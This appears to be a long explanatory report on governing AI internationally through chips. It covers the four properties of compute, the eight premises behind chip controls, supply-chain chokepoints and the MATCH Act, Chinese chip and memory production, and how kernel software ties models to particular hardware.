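# Governing AI internationally through chips: how hardware supply and software interact

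## Why chips are proposed as the point of control

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI models need. In practice it means controlling AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, on changing terms, since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have proposed going further, up to an international agreement under which rival states would count one another's chips and limit what anyone may train on them.

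*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through chips, which is that compute is the AI input governments can most easily see, withhold and count. The argument is about hardware, but the success of this approach depends heavily on software, which determines how many chips a task needs, which chips can do it, and how easily a finished model can spread.

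### What goes into an AI model

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and people with the skill to combine them. Data is the raw material, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms, implemented as software, determine which operations a computer performs on the data. Compute is the capacity to perform those operations.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer has the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance on human feedback.

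The usual measure of progress in the first, predictive stage is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Developers tend to quote the logarithm. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small drops in log-perplexity have accompanied large changes in what models can do, though according to the post, nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

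Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model, called inference, uses the weights to turn a question into an answer. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards.

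This gap explains why most proposals aim at training, but serving millions of users also takes vast numbers of chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. A rule for large data centres would therefore cover both the training of big models and their mass-market use, but not a private copy on a few machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model can also gain capability after training, during inference, by reasoning for longer or producing many candidate answers, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run.

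### Counting compute

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total training compute comes in FLOP, chip speed in FLOP per second. The sum is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Sastry and colleagues use a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation of 30 per cent. With those figures, 10,000 H100s running for 78 days (about 6.7 million seconds) perform

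10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 6.7 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches an outside estimate for the training of GPT-4. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that they assume, the bill comes to roughly $100 million. Doubling the chips would halve the time if utilisation held up, which is why some rules limit total FLOP and others the size of a cluster.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The conversion is convenient but crude, because it ignores memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster works. The formula also leaves out the quality of the algorithms. With better software, the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model.

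For more than a decade, developers have made AI models more capable mostly by using more computation. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to Sastry and colleagues. The computation that chips provided per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending on ever larger clusters. Developers kept spending because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together.

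### Four properties of compute

The argument for governing AI through chips is that compute matters and that governments can control it more easily than data, algorithms or talent, which also matter.

Large-scale training is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Such clusters sit in industrial buildings with power contracts and permits, traces that an algorithm doesn't leave. But a satellite image may show a data centre without showing what it computes, and most large data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

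Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them, as a last resort by unplugging them. Capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are harder to control because once a dataset or paper is public, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

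Chips are also measurable. An inspector can count them and read off their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas no comparable unit exists for the skill of a research team. But a chip count does not show how the chips were used. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

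The last property is a concentrated supply chain, in which several steps have fewer than three suppliers and some have only one. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Unlike the other properties, this concentration could change. Chips will always be physical objects that someone can count and lock up, but more firms could become able to make them.

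The same authors rated each input, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the group that made them had a stake in the subject, since several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion for that reason "healthy". The row for the trained model matters most for what follows. Few organisations can produce a leading model, but once one exists it is about as hard to track as any other file.

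The popular comparison between chips and uranium does not extend to trained models. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive training, whereas knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one. The comparison rests on the fact that enriching uranium and training a model both turn a scarce, countable input into something powerful. Decades of nuclear accounting and inspection suggest that states can police such an input.

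### What control would be for

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three uses of control over compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building and running which AI systems. Governments could require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. Data-centre operators can also learn something about a workload without inspecting its contents. Heim and colleagues observe that a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

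Allocation means deciding who gets chips. It includes subsidised computing for universities as well as export bans. A more ambitious version is a public reserve, like an oil reserve, that would buy most advanced chips and release them faster or slower to set the pace of AI progress.

Control over chips could help enforce rules on AI development. A regulator could cut off access to chips for a developer who broke the rules, or chips could have built-in limits, for example on how many other chips they can connect to at high speed. A more speculative proposal is for chips to start a very large training run only after several parties have each approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

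All of these powers could be abused, and the paper lists surveillance, leaks of trade secrets and the entrenchment of whoever holds them as risks. The main safeguard it proposes is a narrow scope. It estimates that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so a regime could leave nearly all computing alone.

### Denial and mutual limits

Two different international strategies draw on this argument. In denial, one bloc withholds chips from another. American export controls are the leading case. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the reasoning behind these controls to the scaling results and to the policy scholar Ben Buchanan, who argued that advanced chips gave the United States a durable advantage because their production was concentrated and their export could be controlled. The aim of denial is to keep the rival behind, which does not require the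 rival's consent.

Under mutual limits, rival states restrain themselves together. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a full version in which states would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. They would gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and trace new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold, and let one another verify compliance with all these measures. Existing models would keep running. The aim is to stop everyone, including the states that drafted the rules, from training a model past a certain point.

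Improving software affects chip denial and agreed compute ceilings differently. If each chip accomplishes more every year, a bloc with ten times the chips may still keep its lead, so denial can still partly work. An agreed ceiling in FLOP becomes less effective, because a run just below it yields a stronger model each year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) partly answers this problem by arguing that actors with more compute will probably stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences, so an international scheme may only have to govern the frontier as it advances. That is reasonable where defences arrive in time, but it offers little reassurance about a danger that one model below the frontier could cause alone.

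Some advocates want both strategies at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, his plan starts with outside evaluators within each company, moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with coordination between governments worldwide, and he also backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. He reasons that a wide lead over autocracies gives democracies time to slow down. But Sastry and colleagues warn that denying a country chips strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain, which would make AI harder to govern through chips under either strategy.

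### The case in eight premises

The case for controlling chips rests on eight premises. If one of them fails, the case may still hold, but chip controls can achieve less.

1. Chip supply stays concentrated. If many independent makers could produce advanced AI chips, no small group of states could withhold them or count them at the source. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that have already changed hands.

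2. Software cannot easily move to uncontrolled chips. Developers have written much AI code with particular hardware in mind, so a substitute chip can be fast on paper and awkward in use. Control weakens as the same programs come to run well on chips outside the rules, whether a denied country makes them itself or shops sell them for video games.

3. The compute needed stays large. Visibility depends on big clusters with big power bills. In the limiting case that Barnett considers, a single consumer GPU suffices to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and nothing remains for an inspector to find.

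4. Compute tracks danger. Rules count operations because operations are countable, while the thing they are meant to prevent is harm. Gupta and Reddie reject the premise outright, arguing that small systems for specific tasks can serve as weapons. Even Sastry and colleagues grant that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

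5. Owning chips and using them go together. An export ban stops a crate at the border. Most AI developers, however, do not own their chips but rent them over the internet, and a customer can do that from another country.

6. Undeclared chips can be found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) holds that governments could be confident that no covert, dangerous development was under way if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were doing something else. Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation to give them away at a port.

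7. The use of declared chips can be checked. An inspector would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training, without learning military or commercial secrets and against an owner who may be trying to cheat. Ansari finds that the technical mechanisms most necessary for verifying a treaty are also the least mature.

8. The states that matter will take part. For denial, these are the countries that are home to indispensable suppliers. For mutual limits they include every state with a large stock of chips, above all the United States and China. Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other.

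## Where the chip supply chain can be controlled

The case for chip controls assumes, first, that supply stays concentrated. Making an AI chip takes several industries, some with many firms and some with only one. A state that wants to withhold or count chips needs to be able to control only one of these industries, as long as chips can't be made without it.

### From design to server

Production starts with a design, which engineers create in specialised software and send to a factory as a file. This stage is a poor place to control supply because so many companies design AI chips. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, but Google, Amazon and AMD design them too, and The Substrate's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin among Chinese designers. A newcomer needs experienced engineers and design software, which comes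 mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

The factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip. Manufacturers label each generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines place a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can use these machines to make 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning, but each extra exposure takes time and makes defects more likely. ASML held 98.7 per cent of the immersion market in 2024 and Japan's Nikon the rest, according to AI Futures Project's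 *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. An immersion machine costs nearly $90 million and the most advanced EUV systems cost more than $200 million, according to TrendForce (2026).

Money alone would not be enough to create a rival to ASML. An EUV machine has over 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of which, like the German optics maker Zeiss, already led their fields before work on EUV began. The industry took 23 years to go from its first EUV consortium in 1997 to commercial 5 nm chips in 2020. War on the Rocks points out that someone who copied the machines would still lack experience making the parts work together, relationships with suppliers and the skill to maintain the machines.

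Lithography is one step in fabrication. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, attribute almost all fabrication of advanced logic, the part of a chip that computes, to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Samsung and Intel, which also own EUV machines, are the nearest alternatives. A newcomer with the right machines would still need years of adjusting hundreds of steps to raise its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

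A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, or single pieces of silicon, that sits beside the processor and sends it data through thousands of tiny wires. Koopmanschap and Barten name three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They leave out two Chinese firms, CXMT and XMC. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these two can together supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Huawei chips. A new HBM maker has to master dense memory and vertical stacking at once.

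Packaging joins the logic and memory dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. TSMC also dominates packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Larger packages are harder to make, because one failed connection can waste every expensive die inside.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the packaged chips in servers with power, cooling and network links. Many firms can do this work, so this stage is better suited to counting chips than to withholding them. Huawei also competes best at this stage. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips at high speed, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack, and the larger number partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

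### What makes a stage a chokepoint

A stage of production is a chokepoint for a given target and period if every route to the finished product passes through it, the states that want control can impose binding rules on all its suppliers, and the target cannot produce a substitute of comparable quality and volume before the period ends.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, contains a legal version of this test. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), chipmaking equipment qualifies if US export law can reach it and no "country of concern" (China, Iran, North Korea, Russia) makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The bill also lists equipment that qualifies regardless of the test, including anything already under a presumption of denial. A tool could therefore stay on the list after China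 had learned to make it.

Immersion lithography shows why the period matters. China now has its own maker, the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, which plans to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The trade publication Capacity calculates that this equals 3.8 and 11.8 per cent of ASML's capacity in those years. By the bill's test, ASML's immersion machines are still a chokepoint. But Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 of them by the start of 2026, according to an American count reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). A sales ban covers only new machines, and those already delivered can be controlled only through spare parts and maintenance.

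It's also not obvious who controls a chokepoint when a supplier depends on suppliers it can't replace. ASML is Dutch, but its machines use optics from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML bought in 2013. Because the machines contain American technology, the US claims a say over their export under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. China's new machines also depend on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays there have held 2026 output to about five machines. The Aishengna machine will not be an independent source until China replaces those parts.

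China has a chokepoint of its own in minerals. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, including those in the motors that position wafers inside lithography machines. It also produces nearly all primary gallium, which some semiconductors require. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced a much wider rule, modelled on US export controls, that covered foreign-made goods with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content by value. It then suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

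China's hold on mineral refining is strong for a few years and weaker after that. Other countries have ore, and the chemistry of refining is old, so a newcomer mainly needs capital, time, and a willingness to accept pollution and the risk that Chinese producers will undercut its prices. Lithography takes decades to copy, but a ban on new machines affects a country with a stockpile only slowly, whereas a shortage of magnets can stop a factory within months. If other countries restrict chipmaking tools, China can therefore retaliate and do damage long before the restrictions take full effect.

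### What limits Chinese production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is the best gauge of the country's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider because each Ascend is much weaker than an Nvidia chip. Huawei's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent. Huawei's share is probably lower in practice because its software is less mature.

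The scarcest input is HBM. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 estimate by the memory that each chip uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Half use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference in which a model processes its input, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. It saves its HBM for chips used to generate answers.

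More Chinese memory would not by itself close the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's total computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese makers can supply, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get about 9 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly 3 times. Together, these give Nvidia a roughly 100-fold advantage, so if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute. If it also smuggled in ten times the domestic supply, that figure would rise to about 11 per cent.

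The weakness of each chip goes back to fabrication. The leading process of SMIC, China's largest foundry, puts 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips manages 224 million. Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but yield falls steeply as dies grow. The usual first approximation is

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area).

Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave its 950 chip smaller dies than the 910C so that more of them would work, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies and SMIC has to make most of the 950's. The 950's dies measure roughly 400 square millimetres and the 910C's roughly 665. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of dies would work at the smaller size and 26 per cent at the larger. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight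 months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes.

Lithography machines, by contrast, do not yet limit how many chips China can make. iXBT reports a count that includes about 270 of ASML's NXT:1980i machines, and an estimate that one of them could support more than 100,000 chips of the 910C class a year if the factory had everything else it needed. At that rate, 15 machines would cover all of Huawei's 2026 production. The machines are also needed for other products, including phone processors and memory, but there is plenty of spare capacity. However, immersion machines like these do limit how densely China can pack transistors onto a chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5 nm or worse until at least 2030, and from about 2028 the weakness of each chip will start to replace memory as Huawei's main constraint.

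Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, also made by SMIC. Tom's Hardware treats that goal as a test of whether SMIC can sustain much larger volumes than outsiders assume. But even if every Chinese designer met its plans, they would all still rely on SMIC and face the same memory shortage.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment predate those on AI chips. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has gone there since. Later Dutch rules required licences for the more advanced immersion machines but still allowed exports of the older NXT:1980i. China imported about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers such older equipment more dangerous than any Chinese EUV prototype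 because factories can use it to make advanced AI chips at scale.

The other gap in the controls is maintenance. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Both companies keep full-time staff at those factories to calibrate tools and replace parts.

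The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, aims to close both gaps. Its sponsors introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026. The House text would work in stages:

1. Within 90 days of the law's passage, US agencies review which equipment is a chokepoint and which Chinese factories make advanced chips.
2. The government meanwhile asks allied supplier countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to presume denial for sales of that equipment anywhere in China and to require licences for servicing.
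3. By day 240, with one possible extension of 60 days, the agencies either certify that all those allies have complied or name the ones that haven't.
4. For countries on that list, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on the equipment itself, for instance by restricting essential parts. Any American content at all would be enough to bring a machine under US rules.

Under the bill, servicing covers repair, remote diagnosis, training, and updates to software or firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The controls would also extend to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, which could cut Aishengna off from its Japanese components. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the main restrictions.

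Lawmakers have already narrowed the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes an original version that named five Chinese companies and banned a type of etching tool across China. An amendment dropped the etching ban. The House version expires after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates its permanence in calling the resulting controls almost immutable. ChinaTalk's reason is that a president could no longer relax them at will.

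The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but it had not become law as of 5 December 2026. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that three Republican committee chairmen urged Congress on 12 November to pass it within the annual defence bill, and that the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expects this to happen. The Senate version gives allies 150 days, with up to 90 more under certain conditions, and sets a policy of refusing licences for servicing at designated factories.

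The Dutch government wants to stop the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government calls the bill's reach into Dutch exports unacceptable and prefers to decide licences case by case. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection during a visit to Beijing on 25 November, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that the prime minister will now appeal directly to Congress. The dispute bears on the second condition for a chokepoint, because the United States can probably compel ASML only for as long as ASML needs American parts, and compelling an ally gives it a reason to design those parts out.

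Nobody knows how much a servicing ban would disrupt Chinese chip production. IO+ estimates that it would take 12 to 18 months for yields in Chinese factories to degrade, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the tools to stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would halt. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could change employers. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers used as light sources, though a Beijing company makes some and others are already traded unofficially. The factories seem more likely to produce less at higher cost than to shut down.

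### Do controls delay a rival or build one?

Supporters of the MATCH Act expect it to delay China's chipmaking. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China cannot make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. Dassen has a financial interest in the matter, since he estimates that a full servicing ban could cost ASML 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. American toolmakers have one too, because they lost their service business in China while their competitors kept theirs.

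Dassen argues that toolmakers improve a machine by watching it process real wafers in a working factory, and that Chinese factories had little reason to risk wafers on a domestic machine as long as they could buy from ASML. SMEE, the older state-backed lithography firm, built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has hardly sold any. Controls give such firms customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment at home in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required new production lines to source at least half their equipment domestically. According to American Affairs, the contest with the United States over AI increasingly drives this push for domestic tools.

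The case that export controls have delayed China is strongest in lithography. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that domestic efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap and that China made its celebrated 7 nm chips on ASML machines it had stockpiled. But the Chinese government backed SMEE's founding in 2002 to build DUV machines, and it made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Netherlands first withheld a machine. Some of the recent growth would therefore have come without the controls, though nobody can observe how much.

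Much of the disagreement over controls on chipmaking tools comes from treating the tools as one group. Chinese suppliers now have more than 40 per cent of their home market in etching and thin-film deposition, where they were already close to the frontier. Controls on those tools mostly moved sales from foreign firms to Chinese ones. In lithography, the Chinese share is 18 per cent, nearly all of it in older or less demanding uses, and a captive market has not yet made up for the optics and light sources that Chinese suppliers lack. Narrow controls on lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore probably delay China, while broad controls also help fund Chinese competitors.

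The value of that time depends on the strategy. Under denial, the delay has to last only as long as the lead matters. Under mutual limits, China would be a party to the agreement and inspectors could monitor SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's. If a second supply chain emerged, they could still count chips, though they would have more sites to inspect. But a second supply chain would also remove a penalty for leaving the agreement, because China would have less to lose if it could equip its own factories.

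### What would disperse the supply chain

New TSMC or Samsung plants in the United States spread production geographically but leave it with the same companies and suppliers. Making the supply chain less concentrated would take an independent source of lithography machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate how soon China could have one. One method compares China's best machine, a 2025 immersion prototype, with the ASML machines it resembled, which date from 2007. ASML took another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm production, which suggests China could reach it between 2033 and 2036. A second method takes the time the whole industry needed and counts it from the start of China's programme. Combining the two, the group estimates that China could have immersion machines in large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038, and extreme ultraviolet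 (EUV) machines at 5 nm between 2037 and 2044.

The news about Aishengna came a month later. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes a machine that needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's, and JP Morgan's analysts stress that a handful of tools is far from high-volume manufacturing. The first units go to factories for trials. If SMIC runs many of them on commercial wafers in 2027 or 2028, the forecast for immersion machines will look too slow. EUV is further off. China's prototype produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV output, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. Beijing wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even after making working chips,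 ASML took many years to reach commercial production.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked, can hire former ASML staff and take old machines apart, and has a state willing to pay. It could also move more slowly because its suppliers are weaker. Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of their home market in the light-sensitive coatings for DUV and have barely begun on those for EUV. The effect of AI is the hardest factor to judge. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better models could improve simulations and help engineers learn more from each experiment, but engineers would still have to make and test physical parts. ASML spent decades working without such help, so forecasts based on its history may well prove too long.

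A different way of making chips would remove the need for ASML's machines. Researchers in China and the United States are working on particle accelerators as light sources, and an American start-up is trying X-rays. Barnett considers a new manufacturing method unlikely in the near term, since such methods have taken decades to mature.

The supply chain could also come to matter less even if no one catches up with the leading chipmakers. If dangerous models come to need less compute, older processes and smaller factories will be enough to make the chips for them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert factory could make frontier AI chips today, because the work is too complex and the plant too large, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Secret factories become feasible as the compute requirement falls, but they argue that hidden data centres would become unmanageable first,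 since a chip factory is larger and easier to find.

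## Software that ties AI models to particular chips

A country that makes or smuggles AI chips still has to get its models to run well on them. Several layers of software lie between a model and a chip, and engineers have spent years refining them for Nvidia's products. The second premise of the case for chip controls is that this work does not carry over easily to other chips.

### From a line of code to the chip

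Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines a table of numbers representing the text with a table of weights. A developer requests a multiplication with one line of code in a framework, usually PyTorch. The framework checks which kind of chip holds the data and looks for an implementation that suits that chip. A compiler may then merge the multiplication with neighbouring steps and translate the merged steps into instructions for the chip.

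A kernel is the program that runs on the chip itself. It carries out one operation on one type of hardware. For a standard multiplication on an Nvidia chip, the framework normally calls a ready-made kernel from cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library. The driver reserves memory, loads the kernel and starts it. If the matrices are too large for one chip, several chips each multiply a part, and a communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or Huawei's HCCL, combines the results.

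Kernels are hard to write because a chip can multiply numbers much faster than its main memory can deliver them. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the chip a top speed of about 1,034 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations, which the chip could do in 0.13 milliseconds at top speed. A naive kernel that fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication would move 1.4 × 10¹¹ bytes, which would take 34 milliseconds, about 260 times as long.

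A good kernel instead works through the result in square tiles. It copies the numbers for one tile into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and uses each of them many times. For matrices with n rows and tiles t numbers wide,

bytes fetched = 2 × n³ / t.

With tiles 256 numbers wide, fetching also takes 0.13 milliseconds. If the kernel fetches the next batch while multiplying the current one, the chip can in principle run at full speed.

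Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, generalise this limit for Huawei's chips. Their benchmark takes its name from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. The Ascend 910B2 has six kinds of unit that work at the same time, some for arithmetic and some for moving data. If unit k needs time t_k, the shortest possible running time is

T = min (max t_k),

where the maximum runs over the six units and the minimum over all the ways of writing the kernel. The slowest unit sets the pace, and the programmer tries to find the tile sizes and schedule that relieve it. Across the benchmark's 1,060 test cases, moving data was the bottleneck in 63 per cent and matrix arithmetic in only 11 per cent. Top speed is therefore often a poor guide to what a chip will deliver.

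### The same chip with better kernels

A badly written kernel may get only 20 per cent of a chip's potential and a good one more than 95 per cent, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Experienced engineers often spend weeks on one kernel.

In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked this kind of work from outside. With colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, they measured how fast various chips ran V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from the day it was released in April 2026. On AMD's MI355X chip, each user at first got one or two tokens per second, slower than people read. In less than a month, AMD's engineers raised the chip's throughput more than 100-fold, mostly by replacing generic fallback code with dedicated kernels.

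That number is so large partly because AMD's software barely ran the model at first. Some of the gain also came from moving to 4-bit numbers, which the software could not initially handle. Nvidia's B200 is a fairer guide to the gains from mature software, since the model ran well on it from the start. Its output per megawatt still rose by about 70 per cent in six weeks, as much as if its owner had bought 70 per cent more chips.

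Bad kernels can also produce wrong output. Nvidia's own inference program, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel written for models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, and for more than a week the program produced corrupted text under its default settings.

### Many chips working as one

Large models need many chips at once, and these chips spend much of their time exchanging data. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to other chips and collect the results.

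If chips wait while data travels, the total time is computing time plus communication time, but software that overlaps the two can cut the total to the longer of them. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that divides the experts into groups and computes one group while data for another is on its way. DeepSeek puts the theoretical speedup at 1.92 times, and Shan and colleagues infer from this that the version without overlap spends nearly half its time on communication. Faster links would also help, but here software alone can recover most of that time.

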